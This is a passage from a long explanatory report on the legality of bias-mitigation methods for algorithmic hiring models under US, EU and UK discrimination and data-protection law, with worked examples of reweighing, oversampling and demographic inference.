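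| | US disparate impact | EU and UK indirect discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | Applicant proves that a particular practice causes it | Applicant shows facts that suggest a particular disadvantage; no fixed ratio |
| Justification | Employer proves job-relatedness and business necessity | Employer proves a legitimate aim and appropriate means |
| Alternatives | Applicant proves that a less harmful alternative exists and the employer refuses it | Employer proves that its own means are necessary |

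The last row matters most for bias mitigation. If a European employer could have retrained its model to narrow a gap between groups with little loss of validity, it may struggle to prove that the original model was necessary.

European law has no four-fifths rule, although some vendors behave as if it did. Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards (2020), in *What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring?*, examined three hiring systems used in the UK. Two came from US companies, HireVue and Pymetrics, and both tested for bias by EEOC standards. Pymetrics had published a tool that checks compliance with the four-fifths rule. Passing that check does not protect an employer from an indirect discrimination claim in the UK or EU.

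Once an applicant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. In *Meister* (2012), the European Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to see the employer's file on the successful candidate, but that a court may treat an employer's refusal to disclose any information as evidence against it. This could help applicants rejected by an opaque model.

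### When a proxy counts as direct discrimination

Few employers openly use race or sex as model inputs, but other predictors can act as proxies for them. Fabris and colleagues mention voice and appearance as proxies for gender, and names and spoken languages as proxies for a migration background. An employer can try to justify using a proxy if doing so is only indirect discrimination, but usually cannot if it is direct discrimination.

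The leading ruling is the European Court of Justice's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015). In a mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa, Bulgaria, the electricity company CHEZ put meters on pylons, six to seven metres up, to prevent tampering. In other districts it put them at 1.70 metres. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in the Roma district, could not read her meter and suspected that the company was overcharging her. She was not Roma, but the Court ruled that the ban on ethnic discrimination still protected her because she suffered the same treatment for the same reason as her neighbours.

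Although the company's criterion was the district, the Court held that the practice would still be direct discrimination if ethnic origin "determined the decision to impose the treatment". It listed signs that might reveal this. The company used high meters only in districts known to be mainly Roma. It had asserted in other cases that Roma were responsible for most of the tampering, but offered the Bulgarian court no evidence. It also treated every resident as a potential offender, whether or not anyone had touched their meter. Given such facts, the company would have to prove that its reasons had nothing to do with ethnicity. According to Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity*, the company agreed to lower the meters before the Bulgarian court gave judgment.

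Using a criterion that is inseparable from a protected characteristic can also be direct discrimination, whatever the reason for choosing it. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a British council let people swim free once they reached pensionable age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so only he had to pay. The House of Lords found direct sex discrimination, although the council had only wanted to help pensioners. The European Court of Justice reasoned similarly in *WABE* (2021) that an employer's ban on only large religious symbols can be direct discrimination where it is inseparable from particular religions.

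Using a criterion that merely correlates with a protected characteristic, such as part-time work in *Bilka*, leads to indirect discrimination. How much *CHEZ* has narrowed the category of such criteria is debatable, and McCrudden asks in *The New Architecture of EU Equality Law after CHEZ* whether the Court has redefined both direct and indirect discrimination.

In an assessment model, an algorithm usually picks the weights, and this makes it harder to say what "determined" a decision. Three situations need separating:

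- A developer includes applicants' postcodes because of who lives there. This resembles *CHEZ* and is probably direct discrimination.
- A model marks down a feature that belongs almost exclusively to one group. The phrase "women's chess club", which Amazon's abandoned model penalised, comes close, and so would a gap in employment that an applicant labels as maternity leave.
- A model gives weight to something that members of one group have more often, such as unbroken employment. This is normally indirect discrimination, and the employer can try to justify it.

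British courts accept that an interviewer who marks a candidate down because of unconscious prejudice discriminates directly. Weerts and colleagues argue that if such ratings are discriminatory, a model trained to reproduce them is discriminatory too. Removing the obvious proxies may not prevent this, because the model can reproduce the same pattern from several predictors that seem neutral. Removing them may also reduce accuracy.

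*CHEZ* could also affect mitigation. If a developer drops a predictor because it lowers women's scores, a rejected man might argue that sex "determined" his treatment. He would still have to show that he was treated less favourably than a woman in a comparable position, which is difficult if the model scores both of them by the same rule. Scholars disagree about whether dropping a predictor for this reason needs special permission, which would have to come from the law on positive action.

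### Positive action from *Kalanke* to *Lommers*

Article 5 of Directive 2000/43 and Article 7 of Directive 2000/78 allow member states to keep or adopt "specific measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages" linked to a protected characteristic. Article 3 of Directive 2006/54 and Article 157(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union do the same for sex. With few exceptions, these provisions permit positive action but do not require it. An employer therefore also needs permission under national law, and Weerts and colleagues point out that some countries do not extend it to private employers.

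The European Court of Justice set the limits on positive action in five sex discrimination cases. In *Kalanke v Freie Hansestadt Bremen* (1995), a man and a woman were shortlisted for section manager in Bremen's parks department, and a conciliation board judged them equally qualified. Bremen's law gave the job to the woman because women were underrepresented at that level. The Court held that a rule giving women "absolute and unconditional priority" went beyond promoting equal opportunities and imposed equal results instead. It interpreted the exception for positive action strictly because the exception departs from an individual's right to equal treatment.

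Two years later, *Hellmut Marschall v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1997) involved a teacher who had lost a promotion under a similar law, but this one had a saving clause that let a man win if reasons specific to him tilted the balance in his favour. The Court upheld the law. It accepted that employers tend to promote men over equally qualified women because of stereotypes about careers and family, and that equal qualifications therefore do not mean equal chances. But every candidate must get an objective individual assessment, and the criteria that tip the balance towards a man must not discriminate against women.

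*Badeck* (2000) concerned measures for the public service in the German state of Hesse. The Court allowed Hesse to reserve training places for women, partly because men could still train elsewhere, and to set minimum shares of women in temporary academic posts that matched their shares among graduates. In sectors where women were underrepresented, it also allowed Hesse to guarantee interviews to women who met all the conditions for the job, reasoning that an interview is an opportunity and not a final result. The ruling on interviews is especially relevant to models that decide whom an employer interviews.

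In *Abrahamsson* (2000), by contrast, the Court rejected a Swedish rule that let a university choose a woman with sufficient qualifications over a better-qualified man, so long as the difference was not so great as to breach objectivity. The University of Gothenburg had appointed Elisabet Fogelqvist to a chair, although its selection board had ranked a man, Leif Anderson, above her. The Court held that the rule would be unlawful even if it applied only to a limited number of posts. It did accept a preference between candidates of equal or "substantially equivalent" merit, again with an individual assessment.

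In *Lommers* (2002), the Dutch agriculture ministry reserved its subsidised nursery places for female staff and gave fathers places only in emergencies. The Court accepted the scheme because few women worked at the ministry and a lack of childcare might lead them to quit. It treated nursery places as a working condition that helps women compete for jobs, rather than reserving jobs for them. But it required the ministry to give men raising children alone access to places on the same terms as women.

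Taken together, these rulings yield a working test for any preference in selection:

1. The candidates must have equal or nearly equal merit.
2. The preference must not be automatic and unconditional.
3. Someone must assess each candidate individually, and that assessment must be able to override the preference.

The underrepresentation must also be real, and the employer must not go further than necessary to correct it. The EU later wrote a version of the test into Directive 2022/2381 on company boards. When two candidates are equally qualified, listed companies that miss the directive's targets must prefer the one of the underrepresented sex, unless weightier reasons favour the other. Whether the Court would apply the same test to race or religion is uncertain, because all of these rulings concerned sex.

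### Sections 158 and 159 of the UK Act

The *Equality Act 2010* has two provisions on positive action. Section 158 lets an employer take proportionate steps to help a group overcome a disadvantage, meet its particular needs or raise its low participation in an activity. Outreach events and training courses are typical examples. Section 159, not section 158, governs favouring a person in recruitment or promotion because of a protected characteristic. It defines recruitment as the process for deciding whether to offer someone a job, so an employer that favours members of one group when a model screens applicants has to satisfy section 159.

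Section 159 of the *Equality Act 2010* applies if the employer reasonably thinks that a group is disadvantaged or that its participation is disproportionately low. The employer may then treat candidate A, who belongs to that group, more favourably than candidate B if three conditions hold: A is "as qualified as" B, the employer has no policy of favouring A's group in recruitment, and the preference is a proportionate way to address the disadvantage or low participation. According to the government's explanatory notes to the Act, qualification covers suitability, competence and professional performance as well as academic results, judged by whatever criteria the employer uses to decide who is best for the job.

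A program that resolves every tie in favour of one group looks much like a banned policy of favouring that group. Official guidance lets an employer be routinely ready to use positive action, provided it considers each case on its merits. A recruiter could therefore consult the software's output and decide each tie individually, but an employer would be unwise to build the preference into the software.

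### *Furlong v Chief Constable of Cheshire Police*

*Mr M Furlong v The Chief Constable of Cheshire Police*, decided in February 2019, was the first ruling on section 159 by a court or tribunal in England and Wales. An employment tribunal in Liverpool found that the force had directly discriminated against Matthew Furlong because he was a white heterosexual man.

Furlong applied to become a constable in 2017. The force received 675 applications, screened them with a form and a questionnaire, and sent the remaining candidates to an assessment centre. It interviewed 182 people and passed 127. The interviewers recorded detailed evidence about each candidate, but the force reduced it to a pass or a fail and "deemed" everyone who passed to be equal. It then filled its vacancies in a fixed order, starting with candidates who were female, from an ethnic minority, LGBT or disabled, followed by people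 who spoke English as a second language, and then people who already worked for the force. It filled the remaining places by assessment-centre score. Furlong passed the interview but did not get a job.

The tribunal accepted that the force had a legitimate aim and good grounds for thinking that these groups were underrepresented. The force failed on all three conditions of section 159:

- **Equal merit.** The interview forms showed large differences. One successful candidate had scored 27 out of 33, while the panel doubted whether another was ready for the job. The force had also gone back to ranking people by score for the last places, which undermined its argument that they were all equal.
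- **No policy.** Putting the favoured groups first in a large recruitment round had "all the hallmarks of a policy".
- **Proportionality.** The force's outreach and support schemes were already working. The share of ethnic minority officers had risen from 0.61% in 2015 to 1.32% in 2017, compared with 3.09% of the county's population. The force had not analysed the effect of these schemes before trying something more drastic, and the people it left on hold were all white men.

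A paralegal for Furlong rescored the interviews with the force's older marking scheme and calculated that he would have come behind only 56 people for 85 places. The tribunal did not fully trust the method, because the interview forms had changed, but it agreed that he would probably have got the job.

A résumé model that sorts applicants into "likely fit" and "not" produces the same kind of pool as Cheshire's pass mark. An employer that favours women among the "likely fits" cannot claim that everyone in that group is equally qualified, because the model has calculated a separate probability for each of them. According to government guidance that the tribunal quoted, it would generally be wrong to treat two candidates as equal if they scored 71% and 91% on a test with a pass mark of 70%.

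The guidance is more encouraging about candidates who are truly equal. In its example, an accountancy firm has one place left on a 20-person shortlist and several equally good candidates for it. The firm may choose one from an underrepresented ethnic group. The police guidance, quoting an adviser to the European Court, accepts that two candidates are never exactly equal, so there must be some tolerance.

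Tribunals have since taken the same approach. In 2024, three white officers won *Turner-Robson and others v The Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* after the force promoted an Asian sergeant to detective inspector without advertising the post. The law firm note *Promotion of minority ethnic employee without any competitive process*, from Baker McKenzie, reports that the tribunal applied section 159, although the force had acted under a "Positive Action Progression Scheme". These first-instance decisions do not bind other tribunals, but they show that section 159 leaves little room for a blanket preference.

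### Poe's case against "fair" hiring systems

Poe (2023), in *Why Fair Automated Hiring Systems Breach EU Non-Discrimination Law*, applies the European rulings to machine learning and concludes that many mitigation methods are unlawful. He starts from fairness metrics, the formulas that developers use as targets. Common targets include demographic parity, which means equal selection rates for all groups, and equalised odds, which means that the model wrongly rejects qualified people, and wrongly accepts unqualified people, at the same rates in every group.

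If groups differ in the share of their members who are qualified, a model that must select them at equal rates has to overrate some people and underrate others according to group. In the running example, the employer fills 248 places with 185 people from A and 63 from B. Equal rates would mean 149 from A and 99 from B, so 36 people from A would lose their places to lower-scoring people from B. Poe argues that the preference is the same whether the developer edits the training data, changes the loss function or adjusts the scores. The preference grows with the correlation between group and outcome in the original data.

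Poe then compares such systems with the lawful scheme in *Marschall*, where an official first assessed the candidates objectively, used sex only to break a tie and could still override the preference. A "fair" model has the preference inside its weights, so it produces no unadjusted assessment to show whether two candidates are tied, and it has no override. Poe thinks *Abrahamsson* also rules out setting a minimum standard and equalising outcomes among those who meet it. He describes these systems as a high-tech way round law that has been settled for decades.

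Poe's argument is convincing for a model that must reach equal selection rates regardless of the data, but it is weaker for mitigation in general, for two reasons. First, Poe counts any departure from the ground truth as a preference because he treats the ground truth as a reliable measure of merit. It is often an interviewer's or manager's rating, which may not be reliable. Second, he lists the voluntary removal of neutral criteria that disadvantage a group among the "soft" measures that EU law accepts. Dropping a predictor from a model because it disadvantages a group is hard to distinguish from such a measure, even if the developer does it to improve a fairness metric.

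### The reply from Weerts and colleagues

Weerts and colleagues, a team of computer scientists and lawyers, agree with Poe about quotas. They consider separate cut-offs the clearest example, and they accept that any method that forces equal rates on groups with different proportions of qualified people creates "hidden" quotas. They think little mitigation would be lawful if positive action law applied to all of it. But they disagree with Poe about whether it does, because in their view an employer that corrects a discriminatory model is avoiding discrimination and needs no exception.

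They trace the mistake to three false assumptions. The first is that the data are neutral. If recruiters underrated women in the past, their ratings are a poor measure of women's qualifications, and a model that copies them gives men an unfair advantage. Correcting this requires some awareness of sex but brings the scores closer to merit. The second is that the model is neutral. A model that minimises total error may fit a small group badly. Giving that group more influence in training can improve its predictions without making them worse for anyone else, in which case nobody has been treated less favourably. The third is that decisions based on accurate predictions are neutral. Every cut-off reflects a judgement about whether it is worse to reject a good candidate or to accept a bad one, and an employer may weigh the effect on different groups in making it.

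They support this with a Dutch case about the dating app Breeze, whose algorithm recommended dark-skinned and non-Dutch users less often than others. In 2023 the company asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether correcting this would be unlawful preferential treatment. The institute said it would not be, and that the company was obliged to act. The case is some evidence, but it concerned dating rather than jobs, and the institute's opinions do not bind courts.

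Resolving the dispute therefore depends on whether the model's predictions are biased. If the model underrates group B, raising B's scores corrects discrimination. If it predicts B's performance accurately, raising them causes discrimination by putting less productive people ahead of more productive ones, which the Court rejected in *Abrahamsson*. The scores alone are not enough to tell which case applies.

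Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that a gap between groups may come from biased ratings, unequal schooling or both, and that the data cannot show how much each contributes. Standard fairness algorithms do not account for this split either, so they may help the wrong people or correct too much, and a correction that goes too far becomes positive action. It is safer to replace the biased ground truth, for example by training on measured work output instead of interviewers' impressions. An employer that does this has evidence for its correction and scores everyone by the same rule.

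The reply to Poe is stronger than his argument when the ground truth is biased, since no ruling of the European Court requires an employer to preserve its own past prejudice. Poe is probably right about equal selection rates as a goal in themselves, and his critics largely agree. Methods that shrink a gap of unknown origin with a small loss of accuracy fall between these two cases. Few courts have ruled on algorithmic discrimination, so an employer that uses such a method in Europe is relying on academic argument.

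### Which group-specific adjustments could pass

Hickman and colleagues conclude that employers in Europe, as in the US, may not use group-specific methods in a deployed model. This conclusion is less certain for Europe than for the US, because they use US statutes and case law to judge the legality of each method in their tables and support their statement about Europe with only a few lines. The European rulings also leave open a few possibilities that the US ban on adjusting scores by group rules out.

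| Adjustment | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs or bonus points by group | Very likely unlawful | Very likely unlawful |
| Preference within a narrow band of scores, with individual review | Possibly lawful | Possibly lawful, if not a policy |
| Extra interviews for qualified members of a group | Possibly lawful under *Badeck* | Risky |
| Group as a predictor, or a separate model for each group | Doubtful | Doubtful |

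The narrow band is the most promising option. Weerts and colleagues suggest treating two candidates as equally qualified if their scores differ by no more than, say, 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and preferring the one from the underrepresented group. This is a limited form of reject option classification. A recruiter would have to look at each person in the band and be free to choose someone from the other group. Merely confirming the software's choices would not meet the test, and data protection law separately restricts decisions that software makes alone.

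Such a band would do little to close a large gap. Suppose the employer in the running example treats everyone within 0.05 standard deviations of the cut-off as tied. About 21 people from A and 10 from B would be in the band, competing for 15 places. Even if all ten from B got a place, B's total would rise only from 63 to 68, and the adverse impact ratio from 0.51 to 0.57. To reach 0.8 with the same 248 places, the band would have to be about a third of a standard deviation wide, and every person from B in it would have to be chosen ahead of every person from A. A court might well regard that as the automatic preference that the *Kalanke* ruling forbids. The employer's best defence would be that the scores are too imprecise to separate people so close together, but it would have to prove this from the test's error rate.

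Extra interviews are safer if no other candidate loses one as a result. Where national law allows, an EU employer could interview everyone above its usual cut-off and add women from just below it who meet the requirements for the job. The final choice must still depend on merit. The UK position is less favourable to this approach. The police guidance quoted in *Furlong* warns forces not to guarantee that all female or ethnic minority candidates will get through the early stages.

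Using group membership as a predictor is harder to defend, because the model applies it to every candidate, not only to those who are tied. Weerts and colleagues see a possible exception where a predictor works for one group but not for another. If years of unbroken employment predict performance only among men, a model might count them for men and ignore them for women. It would be more accurate about women without giving them extra points for their sex. But a man with a career break would score lower than a woman with the same record, and after *Test-Achats* he would have a strong claim.

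Both EU and UK law require employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled applicants, such as extra time or another form of test. Under section 13 of the UK Act, favouring disabled people is not discrimination against non-disabled people. A British employer may therefore guarantee interviews to disabled applicants who meet the minimum criteria, or set a lower cut-off for them, without satisfying the conditions of section 159.

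## May an employer use applicants' demographic data for mitigation?

An employer needs to know which applicants belong to which group to measure a gap between groups, and usually to narrow it, since even group-agnostic methods such as reweighing need group data during development. *Recommendations for Bias Mitigation Methods* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) points out that many organisations do not collect this data, sometimes because they wrongly believe that the law forbids using it to audit their systems. The paper suggests that people examine a model's reasons for its decisions instead. That might catch a model penalising "women's chess club", but it would not reveal that the model passes 31% of one group and 16% of another.

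European law restricts the collection of some of these data. US federal law mostly restricts what an employer does with them.

### What the GDPR restricts

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the use of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories cover racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, sex life and sexual orientation. Disability normally counts as health data.

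Sex and age are not special-category data, so an employer may use them to test or retrain a model under the GDPR's ordinary rules. The employer needs a legal basis, such as a legitimate interest, and must tell applicants how it uses their data and collect no more than it needs. A European employer can therefore address a gap between men and women far more easily than one between ethnic groups, although equality law forbids both sex and ethnic discrimination.

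Explicit consent is one exception to Article 9, but it is a weak basis in hiring. Consent must be freely given, and European data protection authorities doubt that people can freely refuse an employer. Free consent is more plausible if the form is optional and refusing has no consequences, but then some applicants will leave the form blank, and others may later withdraw their consent.

Another exception, Article 9(2)(g), covers uses that EU or national law permits for reasons of substantial public interest. For a long time, few such laws covered bias testing. The legal scholars Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded in 2023 that the GDPR generally prevented organisations from using special categories of data to check an AI system for discrimination.

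### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes hiring software as high-risk, and its Article 10(5) created a legal basis for such checks, but only for providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems. An employer that bought a résumé screener was a deployer, so it could not rely on Article 10(5) to test the screener for ethnic bias.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed widening the exception in its "digital omnibus", a package to simplify EU digital law. The EU's data protection authorities responded in January 2026 that such processing should still be allowed only when strictly necessary, the National Law Review reported. Parliament adopted the AI part of the package on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The European Union published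 the final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on 24 July, and it took effect three days later. It deletes Article 10(5) and moves the exception to a new Article 4a.

Article 4a keeps the "strictly necessary" standard and the six conditions of the old article:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
2. Technical limits prevent reuse of the data, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
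3. Only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
4. No other party receives the data or has access to them.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not do.

The main change is that the exception now extends to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, if the bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. An employer may therefore test a model it has bought, though the extension does not require it to. The exception already applies so that developers can prepare for the high-risk duties for hiring systems, which start in December 2027.

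The first condition is fairly easy to meet in hiring. Synthetic applicants show only the group differences that someone built into them, so they cannot show how a model treats real applicants. However, an employer may not need identifiable records for long, because once it has counted how many people from each group applied and passed, it can keep the counts and delete the records.

The fourth condition is harder to meet when the employer holds the ethnicity data and its vendor holds the model, because retraining usually requires individual records. The employer can calculate the adverse impact ratio itself and send the vendor only that figure, but the vendor then needs its own labelled sample to correct the model. It is unclear whether a contractor that handles data only on the employer's instructions counts as another party.

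The duty to delete also makes Article 4a hard to use for group-specific methods. A model with separate cut-offs for ethnic groups would need every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as the model was in use, but Article 4a permits only "exceptional" processing that ends when the bias is corrected. Even if a court accepted such processing, Article 4a would not make the resulting decision lawful under equality law.

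EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the package weakens or complicates the safeguards on special-category data. Many more organisations may now collect the data and will have to judge for themselves what is strictly necessary, although the conditions are no looser. A separate omnibus proposal would amend the GDPR. At the start of July it still had to go through the legislative process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

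### The UK's equality-monitoring condition

The UK kept the GDPR's list of special categories after leaving the EU, but it is not bound by the AI Act. Schedule 1 of its Data Protection Act 2018 more directly allows an organisation to use data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation to check whether groups receive equal opportunity or treatment, with a view to promoting equality. The organisation does not need consent, but it must have a written policy and must stop using a person's data if that person objects in writing.

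The condition does not cover processing for "measures or decisions" about a particular person. An employer can therefore compare pass rates by ethnicity, and can probably use the results to improve its model, but cannot use an applicant's ethnicity as a model input when scoring that applicant. Employers may not normally ask about health before offering a job, but the *Equality Act 2010* makes an exception for diversity monitoring.

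### Voluntary self-identification in the US

Title VII does not prohibit employers from asking applicants about their race or sex, but the EEOC has long warned that asking before a job offer suggests the answer will affect the decision. It has advised employers with a legitimate need for the data to collect them separately from the application, originally on a tear-off sheet. Online, employers usually use an optional page with a "prefer not to say" button and store the answers in a database that recruiters cannot open.

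Keeping the data from decision-makers makes applicants less likely to face discrimination and lets an employer sued for disparate treatment show that the recruiter never saw the form. To look for a gap, an analyst matches the answers to the scores by applicant number and calculates the ratio, and the live model never receives the answers.

EEOC chair Andrea Lucas told NPR that only lawyers and human resources staff should know the race and sex of a company's employees. Her remark is not binding and concerned employees, not applicants, but taken literally it would keep this data from the data scientists who retrain a model. A cautious employer might have its lawyers commission the analysis and give the developers coded records without names.

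The Americans with Disabilities Act, however, generally forbids employers to ask about disability before making an offer, with a narrow exception for voluntary self-identification in affirmative action programmes. Developers therefore seldom have the data to test a model for a gap affecting disabled applicants.

### What is left after the EEOC's vote

From 1966, companies with at least 100 employees had to report the race and sex of their workers to the EEOC each year, by job category. The commission voted on 8 December 2026 to end these EEO-1 reports and similar ones from unions, state and local governments and public schools. The EEOC (2026) estimated in its proposal that the rule would affect about 110,000 private employers. California, Illinois and Massachusetts still have their own reporting rules (Claims Journal, *Agency Ends Requirement for Employers to Report Data on Worker Race,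 Sex*, 2026).

The vote makes little direct difference to mitigation, because the EEO-1 reports counted current employees. An adverse impact ratio requires data on all applicants, including those rejected. Employers may still ask applicants to report their own demographic data. The US Chamber of Commerce told the EEOC that many companies plan to keep collecting workforce data to help them comply with discrimination law.

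The July proposal also left in place the general duty to preserve personnel records. Private employers must normally keep application forms and test papers for one year, and state and local governments for two. If someone files a charge, the employer must keep the relevant records, including those of the other candidates for the job, until the case ends. An employer that collects self-identification data should expect EEOC investigators to ask for it. The Uniform Guidelines separately call for records of selection rates by race and sex, but the future of the Guidelines is uncertain.

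The EEOC justified ending the reports partly by repeating the argument in the Justice Department's June opinion that employers might discriminate to correct a statistical imbalance. It added that employers who see no imbalance may wrongly assume they have complied with the law. Both risks are real, but an employer that collects no data cannot find out whether its model is rejecting good applicants from one group. The EEOC's argument is stronger against compulsory reports to the government than against private testing by employers. Even so, it suggests that the commission may be suspicious of an employer that measures a gap and then changes its model.

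### Inferring group from names and faces

An employer with no self-identification data can have software guess. The names, voices and looks that can act as proxies in a hiring model also let a developer label applicants deliberately. The best-known US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines an applicant's surname with their address:

P(group, given surname and area) ∝ P(group, given surname) × P(area, given group)

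Suppose half the people with the applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's area. The probability that the applicant is Black is then 0.5 × 3 / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1), or 75%. The software can assign the applicant to the most likely group, or do so only when the probability passes a threshold.

The error rates depend heavily on the threshold. Kosuke Imai and Kabir Khanna tested a version of the method on Florida's voter register, where voters state their own race, and reported in 2016 that it could identify more than 80% of Black voters while wrongly labelling about 6% of others as Black. In a 2014 study of mortgage borrowers for a lenders' trade association, Charles River Associates found that a strict 80% threshold identified only 24% of Black borrowers.

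Inferring demographic data from faces can be less accurate. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' products on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The products misjudged the sex of at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. In later versions, each company's error rate for darker-skinned women fell by at least 17 percentage points.

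Such errors distort the adverse impact ratio. Take the running example, with 600 applicants from A and 400 from B, and suppose the software recognises 80% of B and wrongly places 6% of A in B. It labels 356 people as B, of whom 36 really belong to A. If the errors have nothing to do with the scores, 17.4% of the people labelled B pass, compared with 29.0% of those labelled A. The ratio appears to be 0.60 when it is really 0.51. The distortion is larger when B is a small share of the applicants, because people from A then make up more of those labelled B:

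| Applicants | True ratio | Ratio with inferred groups |
|---|---|---|
| 600 A, 400 B | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 900 A, 100 B | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| 900 A, 100 B, smaller gap | 0.70 | 0.83 |

In the last row, a model that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it.

Inference can also exaggerate a gap. Software that relies on addresses tends to miss Black applicants who live in mostly white areas, and these applicants may have had better schooling and score higher. If the 80 people from B whom the software misses pass at about the same rate as A, the ratio in the first row appears to be 0.45. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), by Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues, analyses when such methods overstate or understate a disparity. Earlier work had found that they tended to overstate it.

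If the developer knows the error rates and the errors are unrelated to the scores, it can correct the ratio. In the first row, 89.9% of the people labelled B and 12.4% of those labelled A really belong to B, so the developer can set up an equation for each observed pass rate and solve the two for the true pass rates. This correction cannot fix a group-specific method, which would deny 80 members of B their lower cut-off and give it to 36 members of A.

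Inferring applicants' demographic data does not avoid European data protection law either. In a 2022 case about a Lithuanian official's declaration of interests, the European Court of Justice ruled that information that indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation, such as a partner's name, is special-category data. An ethnicity guessed from a surname is likely to be treated the same way, so an employer would still need Article 4a or another exception. The AI Act also bans systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race, religion or sexual orientation, although it allows the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office reported in 2024 that some recruitment tools were guessing gender and ethnicity from applicants' names, often without the applicants' knowledge, and told the providers that such guesses were not accurate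 enough to monitor bias.

US federal law has no comparable ban, but Illinois requires written consent before a company scans a person's face. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools and does not accept inferred race or sex in those audits.

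## Is it lawful to change the training data?

An employer that knows the race or sex of past applicants can use it to change an assessment model's training data, including how much each record counts, which facts about a person the model may use, and the recorded outcomes. Most of these changes affect only past applicants' records, and the same formula then scores every new applicant. The few that also alter a new applicant's data according to group are unlawful in hiring almost everywhere. The rest are probably lawful in the US, although the Office of Legal Counsel treats even a neutral change as discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. In Europe, their lawfulness depends more on why the groups' outcomes differ.

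### Balancing the records

A training set may contain too few people from group B, so the model mostly fits group A. Or it may contain too few people from group B with a good outcome, so the model tends to give the group lower scores.

The most direct remedy for a shortage of people in the training data is to collect more records. *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring*, a Brookings paper by Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas, describes a model that is perfectly accurate for one group and no better than chance for another. The model could still select both groups at equal rates, in which case a four-fifths check would miss the problem. Fixing it takes a wider range of predictors and examples of successful people from varied backgrounds, which adjusting the model can't supply. But new records are slow to gather because each needs a person whose outcome the employer knows.

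Resampling is cheaper because it reuses existing records. Suppose a developer has 100 records of past applicants and wants to predict who passes the interview. Group A has 60 records with 30 passes (50%), and group B has 40 records with 10 passes (25%). The developer can oversample by adding 20 copies of group B's passes, which gives group B 30 passes out of 60 (50%), or undersample by deleting 20 of group A's passes, which leaves group A with 10 out of 40 (25%). Hickman and colleagues rate undersampling the weakest form of balancing because it shrinks the training set, in this case from 100 records to 80.

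Copying ten people's records three times over can make a model learn traits peculiar to those people. A common alternative, the synthetic minority oversampling technique (SMOTE), creates similar records instead. It takes a real record, picks one of its nearest neighbours with the same outcome, and creates a new record at a random point between the two. If one successful applicant has 4 years' experience and a test score of 60, and a neighbour has 6 years and 70, a synthetic applicant halfway between them has 5 years and 65.

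Reweighing keeps every record and changes how much each one counts. Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, two computer scientists, set out the formula in 2012:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The label is the recorded outcome. The numerator is the share of records that would belong to this group and have this outcome if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is the actual share.

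| Records | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, passed | 30 | 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 0.8 | 24 |
| A, failed | 30 | 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1.2 | 36 |
| B, passed | 10 | 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 1.6 | 16 |
| B, failed | 30 | 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 0.8 | 24 |

After weighting, group A has 24 passes out of 60 and group B has 16 out of 40, so both pass at 40%. During training, an error on a group B pass counts twice as much as an error on a group A pass. For algorithms that cannot accept weights, resampling the records in the same proportions has a similar effect.

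Equal pass rates in the training data do not guarantee equal pass rates among new applicants. If experience predicts passing within each group and group B has less of it, group B still scores lower on average after reweighing. Reweighing removes only the extra weight that experience gained from being more common in the group that passed more often.

Weerts and colleagues point out that if the groups' true pass rates differ, balancing the data distorts those rates, and the model's scores may no longer match real probabilities. In the weighted data above, group B's interview pass rate is 40%, but its actual rate was 25%. This matters more to an employer that reads a score as a probability than to one that only ranks applicants.

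### How much oversampling narrows the gap

The best evidence from real hiring comes from Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues (2023), in *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly*. They used data on 2,501 applicants for US jobs in a mostly female service industry. The applicants recorded answers to five interview questions and filled in a questionnaire on traits such as sociability and work ethic. The ground truth was whether the company let an applicant through to the next stage. It let through 60% of white applicants, 46% of Black applicants and 37% of Hispanic applicants, which gives adverse impact ratios of 0.77 and 0.62.

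The researchers changed the training data so that the Black and Hispanic ratios ranged from 0.6 to 1.4. They undersampled successful minority applicants to reach 0.6 and oversampled them to reach the higher values. They tried copies of real records and synthetic records, with and without making the groups the same size. With 11 algorithms and 14 sets of predictors, this produced 9,702 models, each tested on a held-out third of the applicants. The test data kept their original pass rates.

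The table gives results for the most accurate model of each type when it selects half of the applicants. "Balanced" means that the groups had equal pass rates in the training data.

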